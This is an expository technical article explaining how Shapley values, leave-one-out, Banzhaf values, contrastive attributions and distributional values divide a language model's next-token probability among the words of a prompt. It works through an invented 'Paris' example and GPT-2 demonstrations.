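# Explaining the Next-Token Probabilities of Language Models with Shapley Values and Related Methods

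## How can a next-token probability be shared out among the words of a prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Shapley attribution divides this probability among the words of the prompt, giving each word a number for how much it raised or lowered the probability. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people might split what they earn together. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces the rule's use in explaining machine-learning models to a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. A 2017 method called SHAP made it a standard tool in the field.

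### From text to a probability

Language models handle text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The blog essay *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* takes the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which breaks into eight tokens, among them " Kr", "usty" and "ab". From these eight the model computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a vocabulary can hold some 200,000 entries. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $\theta_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

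$$P(j \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_k}}.$$

The results are all positive and sum to one. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by $e$, about 2.7, so the probability of every other token falls. In the essay's example, "No" is the most likely token, with a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%.

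That 36% is the conditional probability of a token given the text before it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) stress in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that the architecture is supposed to model these probabilities, and that multiplying them in sequence gives the probability of a whole response. We need only a single token to set up the method.

If the question had been "Is this the?", the model would presumably have given "No" a different probability. An attribution to the prompt relies on such comparisons. It takes the gap between the token's probability under the full prompt and its probability under a stripped-down baseline, and reports how much of that gap each word accounts for. A word's number is positive if its presence raised the probability and negative if it lowered it. These numbers relate the model's inputs to its outputs without explaining how the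 network got from one to the other. Shilpika and colleagues state explicitly that their own score, which they also build from output probabilities, does not attempt to describe the model's decision process. An advantage of this approach is that it requires only running the model on altered prompts and reading the probabilities, without access to the weights. Some companies withhold even the probabilities, and the essay names GPT-5 and Claude as models that came without them.

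### The game

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a payoff to each subset of players, called a coalition. Here the players are parts of the prompt, and a coalition $S$ represents the version of the prompt that keeps only the players in $S$. A removal rule determines what the model receives in place of the absent players; the simplest rule deletes them. The payoff $v(S)$ is a number computed from the model's output for that version of the prompt, such as the probability of a chosen token.

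The rest of this section uses an invented example, with numbers that do not come from a real model. The prompt is "The capital of France, on the Seine, is" and the next token is "Paris". The players are A ("capital"), B ("Seine") and C ("France"), and the other words always stay in place. Three players form eight coalitions, so the game consists of eight numbers, one for each coalition.

| Players present | Probability of "Paris" |
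|---|---|
| none | 0.01 |
| A | 0.01 |
| B | 0.08 |
| C | 0.04 |
| A, B | 0.10 |
| A, C | 0.60 |
| B, C | 0.30 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 |

A player's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when that player joins a coalition. For "capital", it depends heavily on which other words are already present. The word adds nothing to the bare prompt, 0.02 when only "Seine" is present, 0.56 when only "France" is present, and 0.60 when both are. None of these four figures is obviously the effect of "capital".

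Shapley's answer was to average the marginal contributions. Shapley (1967) later restated the method for economists in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. The players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and a player's value is their expected marginal contribution when they join. With three players there are six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
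|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| A, C, B | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| B, A, C | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| B, C, A | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| C, A, B | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.297** | **0.182** | **0.412** |

The order in which words join does not affect their order in the sentence. When "France" joins before "capital", both still take their usual positions.

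Written as a formula, with $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of players that come before player $i$ in the order $\pi$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Many of the orders repeat the same comparison. What a player adds depends only on which players are already there, whatever sequence they arrived in, so one can group the orders by that set:

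$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(s)\,\bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr), \qquad w(s) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out $i$, and $s$ is the number of players in $S$. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains in a derivation for teams of models, the weight $w(s)$ is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can be arranged in $s!$ ways, and the players after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ ways. For three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. "Capital" therefore gets $\tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.02) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.56) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) = 0.297$, the same as before.

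### Four axioms, read for a prompt

The Shapley value is one of many ways to average marginal contributions. The usual argument for it is that it alone satisfies the four conditions that *WeightedSHAP* (2022) lists for feature attribution: efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity.

Efficiency requires the shares to sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, here $0.90 - 0.01 = 0.89$. Each row of the table of orders sums to 0.89 because every intermediate payoff is added once and subtracted once, so the averages also sum to 0.89. The words' shares therefore account for the whole rise over the baseline, but not for the baseline itself. Game theorists often set $v(\emptyset)$ to zero, but Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that an empty string is still a valid input to a language model and produces an output. They also show that efficiency can fail when the payoff comes from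 freshly sampled answers, since two draws for the same coalition may differ and so not cancel. A probability taken straight from the softmax avoids this problem because it is fixed for each coalition.

The symmetry axiom gives equal shares to two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. Exact ties must be rare in language, because even two copies of the same word have different positions and neighbours. Naudot and colleagues therefore treat the axiom as a conditional guarantee that two players receive equal credit if their measured effects match in every such coalition.

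The null-player axiom assigns zero to a word that never changes the probability, whatever other words are present. A word can also get zero if it raises the probability alongside some words and lowers it alongside others, because these effects can cancel in the average. Users of attributions can therefore easily mistake a zero for proof that a word has no effect.

Under the linearity axiom, if one game's payoff is the sum of the payoffs of two other games, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the other two. Naudot and colleagues set this axiom aside because they never combine games, but it is useful for next-token probabilities. The probability that the model continues with either "Paris" or "Lyon" is the sum of two probabilities, so each word's share in the combined probability is the sum of its two separate shares. The probabilities of all tokens sum to one for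 every coalition, and a payoff that is always one gives no word any credit. Each word's shares, added over the entire vocabulary, must therefore come to zero. If "France" raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.412, it lowers the total probability of all other tokens by 0.412.

The number of axioms varies between textbooks. The *Shapley value* entry of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics has three, with the null player folded into a stronger form of efficiency. Either list leaves only one possible rule, and the reason is easy to follow on the example. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, use the fact that one can build any game from simple pieces, each of which pays out only when all members of a certain group are present. The "Paris" game, measured from its baseline, breaks up as follows:

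- "Seine" alone brings 0.07 and "France" alone brings 0.03. "Capital" alone brings nothing.
- "Capital" and "France" together bring a further 0.56, "Seine" and "France" a further 0.19, and "capital" and "Seine" a further 0.02.
- All three together bring a last 0.02.

Within each piece, the null-player axiom gives zero to every word outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency require the words in the group to split the amount equally. By linearity, a word's total is the sum of its shares across the pieces. "Capital" gets half of 0.56, half of 0.02 and a third of 0.02, which again adds up to 0.297.

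This decomposition shows that all the credit for "capital" comes from interactions, the parts of the payoff that appear only when several players are present together. The equal split of the 0.56 between "capital" and "France" is a convention that follows from the axioms. Nothing in the model's behaviour shows that each word deserves half. A reader who sees only the three final shares cannot tell that "capital" is useless without the other words.

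### Leave-one-out and other weights

The most obvious way to measure a word's importance is to take it out and see what happens. Researchers call this the leave-one-out score:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

In the example, leave-one-out gives 0.60 for "capital", 0.30 for "Seine" and 0.80 for "France". These scores sum to 1.70, which is nearly twice the 0.89 rise to be explained and well above 1, the maximum for a probability. The excess comes from interactions between words. Taking out "capital" removes the 0.56 that it produces jointly with "France", and taking out "France" removes the same 0.56, so leave-one-out counts the full amount in both scores. Naudot and colleagues prove the general point with the smallest possible case, in which two players together produce 1 and separately produce nothing. Each player gets a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2.

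Redundant words cause the reverse error. If two inputs play the same critical role and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that leave-one-out then scores both at zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal, non-zero credit. In an economic example from Shapley's 1967 paper, some players own a left glove and others a right glove; a pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value gives the left glove's owner about $0.67 and each of the others about $0.17. Leave-one-out would give the owners of the right gloves nothing, although no pair can be made without a right glove. Prompts contain many redundant words, because people repeat themselves and one part of a sentence often reveals another.

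Leave-one-out and the Shapley value nevertheless belong to one family. Franceschi and colleagues write every member of it as an average of marginal contributions,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^i(S) \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

where the coalition weights $p^i(S)$ are probabilities that sum to one. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest coalition, everyone except $i$. Its mirror image adds each word to the bare prompt and puts all the weight on the empty coalition. The Banzhaf value, another import from game theory, weights all coalitions equally. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) observes that it often ranks features much as the Shapley value does, but that its shares generally fail to sum to the total. The table applies all of these weights to the "Paris" game.

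| Method | Weight: no other player | Weight: each single other player | Weight: both other players | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.297 | 0.182 | 0.412 | 0.89 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.295 | 0.180 | 0.410 | 0.885 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| Add one to the bare prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

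Every row uses the same payoffs, but "Seine" is the least important word by three of the methods and the most important by the fourth.

Dubey and colleagues drop efficiency, keep the other conditions, and add that a player's share must never be negative in a game where adding players never lowers the value. They call the rules that meet these conditions semivalues. Under a semivalue, player $i$'s share is the average amount it adds when a number $t$ is drawn between 0 and 1 and each of the other players is included independently with probability $t$. The distribution of $t$ determines the weights. Fixing $t$ at 1 gives leave-one-out, and fixing it at one half gives Banzhaf. Drawing $t$ uniformly from the whole interval gives the Shapley value, the only semivalue that is also efficient.

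Whether the scores need to satisfy efficiency depends on what they are for. Dubey and colleagues consider it natural for fair division but unnecessary for measuring a player's prospects in a game. *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which addresses the related problem of valuing training examples, adds that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change their ranking. The scores therefore don't have to add up to the correct total if someone only wants to know which word mattered most, but they do if someone wants to say that "France" supplied 0.412 of a rise of 0.89.

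For language models, the weights also matter because they determine what kind of text each method feeds to the model. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) restates the weights by coalition size. Shapley gives every size the same total weight, while Banzhaf follows a binomial distribution. In a prompt of 101 words, each of them a player, about a tenth of the Shapley weight for any word falls on coalitions with fewer than ten of the other 100 words. Almost all of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions with between 35 and 65 of them. Leave-one-out uses only the full prompt and versions of it with a single word missing, which has the advantage that the text still looks roughly like ordinary writing. It also needs only $n+1$ runs of the model for $n$ players, whereas exact Shapley values need $2^n$ and so have to be replaced by sampling estimates beyond a couple of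 dozen players. Theory does not settle which sizes deserve the most weight. *Data Banzhaf* and similar work came out of data pricing, where small coalitions are more informative because they expose mislabelled examples better, but *WeightedSHAP* reports that this preference does not necessarily carry over to attribution.

### What the formula leaves open

The Shapley formula requires a payoff for every subset of players, but its axioms don't specify how to compute those payoffs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large class of explanation methods by how they remove inputs, which model behaviour they record, and how they summarise each input's influence. The Shapley value determines only the summary, so we still have to choose how to remove inputs and which behaviour to use as the payoff. With a prompt, we also have to decide what counts as a player, which is mostly unnecessary for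 a spreadsheet with fixed columns.

The example used three words as players for convenience, but it could have used every token or treated "capital of France" as one player. If A and C merge into a single player, that player receives 0.705, and the share of "Seine" rises from 0.182 to 0.185. The change is small here, but it comes only from grouping the players differently, since the prompt and the model stay the same.

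The removal rule determines what the eight altered prompts contain. Under deletion, the empty coalition is "The of, on the, is", a string nobody would write, and the 0.01 in the first row is the model's output for that string. A different rule would change the table. Shilpika and colleagues remove one token at a time and average over every token that could replace it, weighting each by how well it fits the rest. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, leaves the input intact and uses an attention mask, which keeps the network from using chosen positions.

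These two papers also use different payoffs. Shilpika and colleagues use the log-probability of the response. The study of image models uses how far the whole next-token distribution moves from the one the model gives for the text alone. Even with a single token and a fixed set of prompts, the choice of scale can reorder the results. By itself, "Seine" raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.08. That step is less than a quarter of its step from 0.60 to 0.90 when the payoff is the probability, but about five times as large when the payoff is the log-probability.

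## Should the game pay out probabilities, log-probabilities or contrasts?

The payoff determines what the words' shares add up to. If the payoff is the probability of "Paris", the shares of the three words in the invented example add up to 0.89, the rise from 0.01 to 0.90. If it is the natural logarithm of that probability, they add up to ln 0.90 − ln 0.01 = ln 90, or about 4.50, because "Paris" is 90 times as likely after the full prompt as after the bare one. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), give a third total. Every row below uses the same eight prompts and model outputs, but the ranking of the words changes.

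| Payoff | A ("capital") | B ("Seine") | C ("France") | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.297 | 0.182 | 0.412 | 0.890 |
| Log-probability | 0.855 | 1.548 | 2.097 | 4.500 |
| Log-odds | 1.653 | 2.103 | 3.036 | 6.792 |

"Capital" outranks "Seine" when the payoff is the probability, and "Seine" outranks "capital" on both logarithmic scales.

### Differences and ratios

On the log scale, a marginal contribution is the logarithm of a ratio, since ln p′ − ln p = ln(p′/p). Adding "Seine" to the bare prompt multiplies the probability of "Paris" by eight, a contribution of 2.08. Adding "capital" to the other two words triples it from 0.30 to 0.90, a contribution of only 1.10. The two coalitions in which "Paris" starts at 0.01 supply about 70% of the share of "Seine" on the log scale, but only 21% on the probability scale.

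Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. A word's probability share measures how much more often the model would produce "Paris" because of that word. Out of a hundred draws, "capital" accounts for about 30 and "Seine" for about 18. A word's log-probability share, once exponentiated, gives the factor by which the word raised the probability. These factors are 2.4 for "capital", 4.7 for "Seine" and 8.1 for "France", and they multiply to 90.

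The scale also affects whether two words seem to interact. On the probability scale, "Seine" and "France" together add 0.19 more than the sum of their separate increases. On the ratio scale, "Seine" multiplies the bare probability by 8, "France" multiplies it by 4, and the two together multiply it by 30, nearly the 32 expected if they acted independently. "Capital" and "France" interact on either scale, since "capital" alone changes nothing and the pair multiplies the probability by 60.

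Logarithms make small effects on unlikely tokens visible. A word that cuts a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers a probability payoff by less than 0.001 but a log-probability payoff by 4.6. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, similarly notes that when parts of the network push an answer down, their effect shows in the logits but can vanish after the softmax.

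The same sensitivity is a weakness when the prompts are fragments that nobody would write. If the model had given "Paris" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 after "The capital of, on the, is", the probability share of "capital" would fall only from 0.297 to 0.294, but its log-probability share would fall from 0.855 to 0.087. A log-scale attribution can therefore depend heavily on the tiny probabilities that the model assigns after broken text, which we have the least reason to trust.

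Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of a word's Shapley value. For example, the first of two words might raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 on its own but lower it from 0.90 to 0.80 when the second is present. The first word's Shapley value is then −0.03 in probability and +0.75 in log-probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements in logit and probit regression, two simple models that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The shares for the weighted sum (the log-odds, in a logit model), the probability and the final yes-or-no decision could differ in their baseline, in the sign of a feature's share and in which feature ranked first. They concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

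The yes-or-no payoff matters for language models because some companies withhold probabilities. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that one can still record whether a chosen token is the model's top choice, though the resulting explanation is much rougher. If "Paris" came first only when both "capital" and "France" were present, those two words would get 0.5 each and "Seine" would get nothing. These values reasonably explain why "Paris" became the top choice, but they miss any effect "Seine" had on its probability without changing the top choice.

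### Log-odds and saturation

Log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it can rise very little once a token is nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 handles competing instructions, gives the example of a rise in probability from 99% to 99.9999%. The model's logits change a lot, but the log-probability grows by only 0.01. The log-odds grow by 9.2.

*Forbidden Facts* also connects log-odds to Bayes's rule, under which each new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount, the log Bayes factor, to the log-odds of a hypothesis. A log-odds payoff therefore measures how much evidence a word supplied for one token against all the others together. This interpretation is exact for a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent pieces of evidence. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that in the two-class case, with a suitable reference distribution, each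 input's contribution to the log-odds equals its Shapley value up to a fixed shift. The words in a language model's prompt need not act as independent evidence, and in the "Paris" game "capital" and "France" still interact strongly in log-odds.

If the removal rule fills a gap with several alternative words and averages the results, one must also choose whether to average the probabilities and then take the log-odds, or to average the log-odds directly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example where the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. The two procedures define different games and can give different shares, though a user might call both "Shapley values of the log-odds".

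### Raising a token or lowering its rivals

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p(y) = \theta_y - \log \sum_k e^{\theta_k},$$

where $\theta_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The last term is the normaliser. It lets a word raise the probability of "Paris" without touching that token's logit, merely by lowering the logits of its rivals. With a vocabulary of two tokens, let "Paris" have a logit of 2 and its rival a logit of 3. "Paris" then has a probability of 27%. If a word lowers the rival's logit to 1, the probability of "Paris" becomes 73%, although its own logit is still 2. Probability, log-probability and log-odds all credit the word for this rise.

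The same problem arises in activation patching, which overwrites part of a network's internal state with values from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that log-probabilities make it hard to distinguish boosting one token from suppressing others, though the two probably involve different mechanisms.

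Using the raw logit as the payoff would separate the two cases, but logits have an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. A word that did exactly this would receive a share of 1 for every token in the vocabulary without affecting the model's behaviour. Subtracting the average logit from each one removes the common shift, but the average is a somewhat arbitrary point of comparison. The raw logit is the network's internal score for a token, which may interest someone studying the network but is not the same as how likely the token is.

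### Why this token and not that one?

A contrast takes the difference between the log-probabilities of two candidate tokens, $y$ and $z$. The normaliser is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\log p(y) - \log p(z) = \theta_y - \theta_z.$$

The arbitrary baseline of the logits cancels too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this logit difference as the log-odds between the two candidates, which ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Because the Shapley formula is linear in the payoff, each word's share of the contrast is the difference between its two separate shares:

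$$\phi_i(\log p(y) - \log p(z)) = \phi_i(\log p(y)) - \phi_i(\log p(z)).$$

To see what this does, we can add Rouen, another French city on the Seine, to the example as a competing answer. Its probabilities below are again invented.

| Players present | "Paris" | "Rouen" | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.30 |
| A | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.002 | 3.00 |
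| A, B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| A, C | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.61 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 |

The Shapley values, rounded to two decimals, are:

| Payoff | A ("capital") | B ("Seine") | C ("France") | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Paris" | 0.85 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 4.50 |
| Log-probability of "Rouen" | −0.53 | 2.47 | 1.06 | 3.00 |
| Contrast, "Paris" against "Rouen" | 1.38 | −0.92 | 1.04 | 1.50 |

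"Seine" has a large positive share in the probability of "Paris" but a negative share in the contrast, because it increases support for "Rouen" even more. "Capital" ranks last for the probability and first for the contrast. The contrast explains why the model prefers Paris to Rouen, but not why it names a city on the Seine at all.

The subtraction is not exact for log-odds, because the log-odds of "Paris" minus the log-odds of "Rouen" contain an extra term, ln((1 − p(z))/(1 − p(y))), which is small only when both probabilities are small. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to computing log-odds attributions for every class separately. Adding a single feature's shares to the baseline gives class probabilities that may not sum to one. They use ratios between classes instead, which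 leads to attributions for whole distributions.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among the measures they compare. They argue that a part of the network can easily add a fixed amount to it, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This argument is good for the internal components they study, which add their outputs to a running sum, but weaker for words in a prompt, whose effects pass through the whole network and need not add up on any scale.

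They also describe how the measure can mislead. A contrast can rise because the preferred token gained or because the rival lost, so they advise checking the two separately. In activation patching, an intervention that damages the model can pull its output towards a uniform distribution, which lowers a strong rival's probability. Deleting words could have a similar effect if the remaining text is so garbled that the model no longer favours either token, and a word might then get credit for keeping the sentence coherent.

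The choice of measure has affected results in practice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared effects at different tokens to examine where in a prompt GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. Probability put more emphasis on the last token of the subject than the logit difference did. With one method of corrupting the prompt, the ratio measuring that emphasis was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. The same applies to Shapley values, because a program that stores the logits from every altered prompt can calculate all of the payoffs above from one set of runs.

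### A worked example in the SHAP library

*Text to Multiclass Explanation*, a demonstration in the SHAP software library, applies these ideas to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The prompt is "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". The program treats each of the 100 most likely next tokens under the full prompt as a separate class and uses its log-odds as the payoff. It keeps the same 100 tokens for the altered prompts, so it can follow a token even when that token stops being likely. The SHAP code calculates the log-odds after the softmax, so the scores of other tokens can affect them.

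The program replaces each run of absent tokens with a single "...". The baseline, when all tokens are absent, is thus the model's output after "..." alone. According to the SHAP documentation, each coalition produces one altered text, with no averaging over possible replacements.

The top token is "cave". Its log-odds rise from −12.57 at the baseline to −2.91 with the full prompt, which means its probability rises from about 1 in 290,000 to about 5%. The scores of the 15 tokens add up to this rise of 9.66. The final "a" receives 4.80, the "in" before it 2.87, "living" 1.27, and the two pieces of "unicorns" 1.20 together. "Shocking", "finding" and "scientists" all have small negative scores.

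For text, SHAP defaults to its *Partition explainer*, which works through a hierarchy of neighbouring tokens. It computes Owen values, a version of the Shapley value that uses only coalitions compatible with the hierarchy.

Nearly 80% of the rise goes to the last two tokens, "in" and "a". This makes sense because a noun, probably a place, would follow "living in a", whereas GPT-2 would be unlikely to continue a bare "..." with "cave". But the same two words would also make "forest" and "desert", the second and fourth tokens on the list, more likely. Explaining why the model gave "cave" a higher probability than "forest" requires the difference between their scores. The demonstration calculates both scores, and subtracting one from the other gives approximately the right contrast as long as both probabilities stay small.

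### Contrastive explanations since 2021

Researchers had already faced this problem with other attribution methods. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) asked why a classifier had labelled a person a dentist rather than an accountant, or a dentist rather than a surgeon, and gave different evidence for each comparison. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this approach to next-token prediction. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and ordinary methods tend to credit "from", which explains the "-ing" but not the choice of verb. Yin and Neubig's method credited "dog" when they contrasted "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they contrasted it with "walking".

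They adapted two methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and one based on erasing a token. The erasure method computes

$$\bigl(q(y \mid x) - q(y \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr) - \bigl(q(z \mid x) - q(z \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt with token $i$ zeroed out. This is the leave-one-out score for a contrastive payoff. To test the methods, they took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "themselves" against "herself", and checked whether the scores picked out the word that settles the matter. The contrastive versions did so better overall on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar open model, and usually gained most when the deciding word was far from the prediction. The ordinary versions did not always beat random scores.

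Their user study showed a smaller benefit. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had favoured, giving 4,000 answers. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with one of the gradient methods, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure they were right 63.1% of the time, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. The gain of about a point and a half from contrastive explanations is modest, given that they were better suited to a choice between two tokens.

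Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found even less difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations in text classification. They compared explanations from three kinds of model on four datasets, and collected human annotations for 100 biographies. The two kinds of explanation largely agreed for both the models and the people, and matched the human annotations equally well. The number of possible outputs may account for much of the gap between these results. With only two labels, the contrast equals the log-odds of one of them, whereas a next-token prediction involves grammar, topic and word choice at once.

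More recently, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrasts to diagnose errors in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They studied 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instructions, agent tasks, mathematics and code. For each failure, they looked for the earliest wrong token and an alternative that would put the model back on a correct path, and attributed the logit difference between the two. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and so avoids running the model on coalitions. Their version does not strictly preserve the total score, so it lacks the efficiency property of Shapley values.

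In one case, the model wrote a comma despite instructions to avoid them. The word "commas" in the prompt counted against the error in a larger model but not in the smallest one. After reading the input scores by hand, the authors judged that the scores alone revealed most of the failures they analysed on three of the benchmarks. Their masking test is firmer evidence, because hiding an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

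Only about 200 of the 926 failures had a pair of tokens that met Tan and colleagues' criteria, which included a logit difference above 1. Many errors have no single wrong token with an obvious replacement, so a contrast between two tokens cannot describe them. Mathematical errors were hard to explain even when a clean pair existed. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.4, one model chose 0 over 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this choice may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

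## How can the whole next-token distribution be attributed, and not just one number?

A contrast between "Paris" and "Rouen" covers two tokens out of a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. We can cover the rest by computing a Shapley value for every token's probability, which gives each word of the prompt a long list of shares. The list shows which tokens gained and which lost, but not how the gains and losses match up. If changing "he" to "she" lowers "pilot" and "manager" and raises "nurse" and "designer", the list does not show whether "nurse" replaced "pilot" or "manager". A single measure of distance, like the KL divergence that *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* uses as its payoff, shows how far a distribution moved relative to a reference, but not which tokens changed.

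Franceschi and colleagues keep the whole distribution by making each word's attribution a random variable, which they call a distributional value. It describes how the word changes the token the model produces, for instance from "pilot" to "nurse", and how often each change occurs.

### From a number to a random token

In the games so far, the payoff $v(S)$ was a number. Here it is a token, drawn at random from the model's next-token distribution for the coalition $S$. To make the randomness explicit, Franceschi and colleagues write the draw as a fixed function $g$ of two inputs, the altered prompt $x_S$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$:

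$$v(S, \varepsilon) = g(x_S, \varepsilon).$$

Once the noise $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the output is fixed too. The function must be exact, meaning that when $\varepsilon$ is drawn at random, it outputs each token with that token's softmax probability. Statisticians call such a function a reparameterisation of the distribution.

The stochastic marginal contribution of player $i$ is the difference between two outputs that use the same noise,

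$$v(S \cup \{i\}, \varepsilon) - v(S, \varepsilon).$$

To subtract one token from another, we represent each token $r$ in a vocabulary of $d$ tokens as a list $e_r$ of $d$ numbers, with a 1 in the token's own position and zeros elsewhere. The difference $e_r - e_s$ then means that adding the player changed the output from token $s$ to token $r$, and a list of zeros means that the output didn't change.

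Sharing the noise matters because two separate draws would often differ even if the word had no effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 both with and without some irrelevant word. Two independent draws would give different tokens 54% of the time, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the word. With shared noise and a sensible $g$, the two outputs are always the same.

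The last step is to average over coalitions. One draws a coalition $S$ with the usual coalition weights, draws the noise, and records the flip. The distributional value $\xi_i$ is the result, and its distribution is

$$P(\xi_i = e_r - e_s) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p^i(S)\, P\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}, \varepsilon) = r \text{ and } v(S, \varepsilon) = s\bigr).$$

Franceschi and colleagues call this the transition probability from $s$ to $r$. They also define an importance score, the probability that the player changes the output in any way at all:

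$$\iota_i = 1 - P(\xi_i = 0).$$

### One marginal contribution with Gumbel noise

Franceschi and colleagues use Gumbel noise to choose among many tokens. For each token, they draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute $-\ln(-\ln u)$, and add the result to the token's logit. The token with the highest total wins. Each token's probability of winning is exactly its softmax probability, a standard result often called the Gumbel-max trick.

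Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 without a certain word, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 with it. The natural logarithms of these probabilities can serve as logits. Without the word, the logits are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and adding the word swaps the first two.

If the noise is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the totals without the word are −0.41, −0.90 and −1.90, so the output is token 1, which has the highest total. With the word, the totals are −1.10, −0.21 and −1.90, so the output changes to token 2. If the noise is instead 0.2, −0.8 and 1.8, the totals without the word are −0.31, −2.00 and −0.50, and the output is again token 1. With the word, they are −1.00, −1.31 and −0.50, and the output changes to token 3. The word doesn't change token 3's probability, but token 3 had a close second-highest total, and the word lowers token 1's total below it.

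Nobody needs to simulate this, since exact formulas exist. Write $p_j$ for the probability of token $j$ without the word and $p'_j$ for its probability with the word. The chance that both draws give token $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(p_j/p_i,\; p'_j/p'_i\right)}.$$

For token 1 this is 1/(1 + 2 + 1/3) = 0.3. Token 2 also gets 0.3, and token 3 gets 1/13, or 0.077. These sum to 0.677, the probability that the draws agree, so the word changes the output with probability 0.323.

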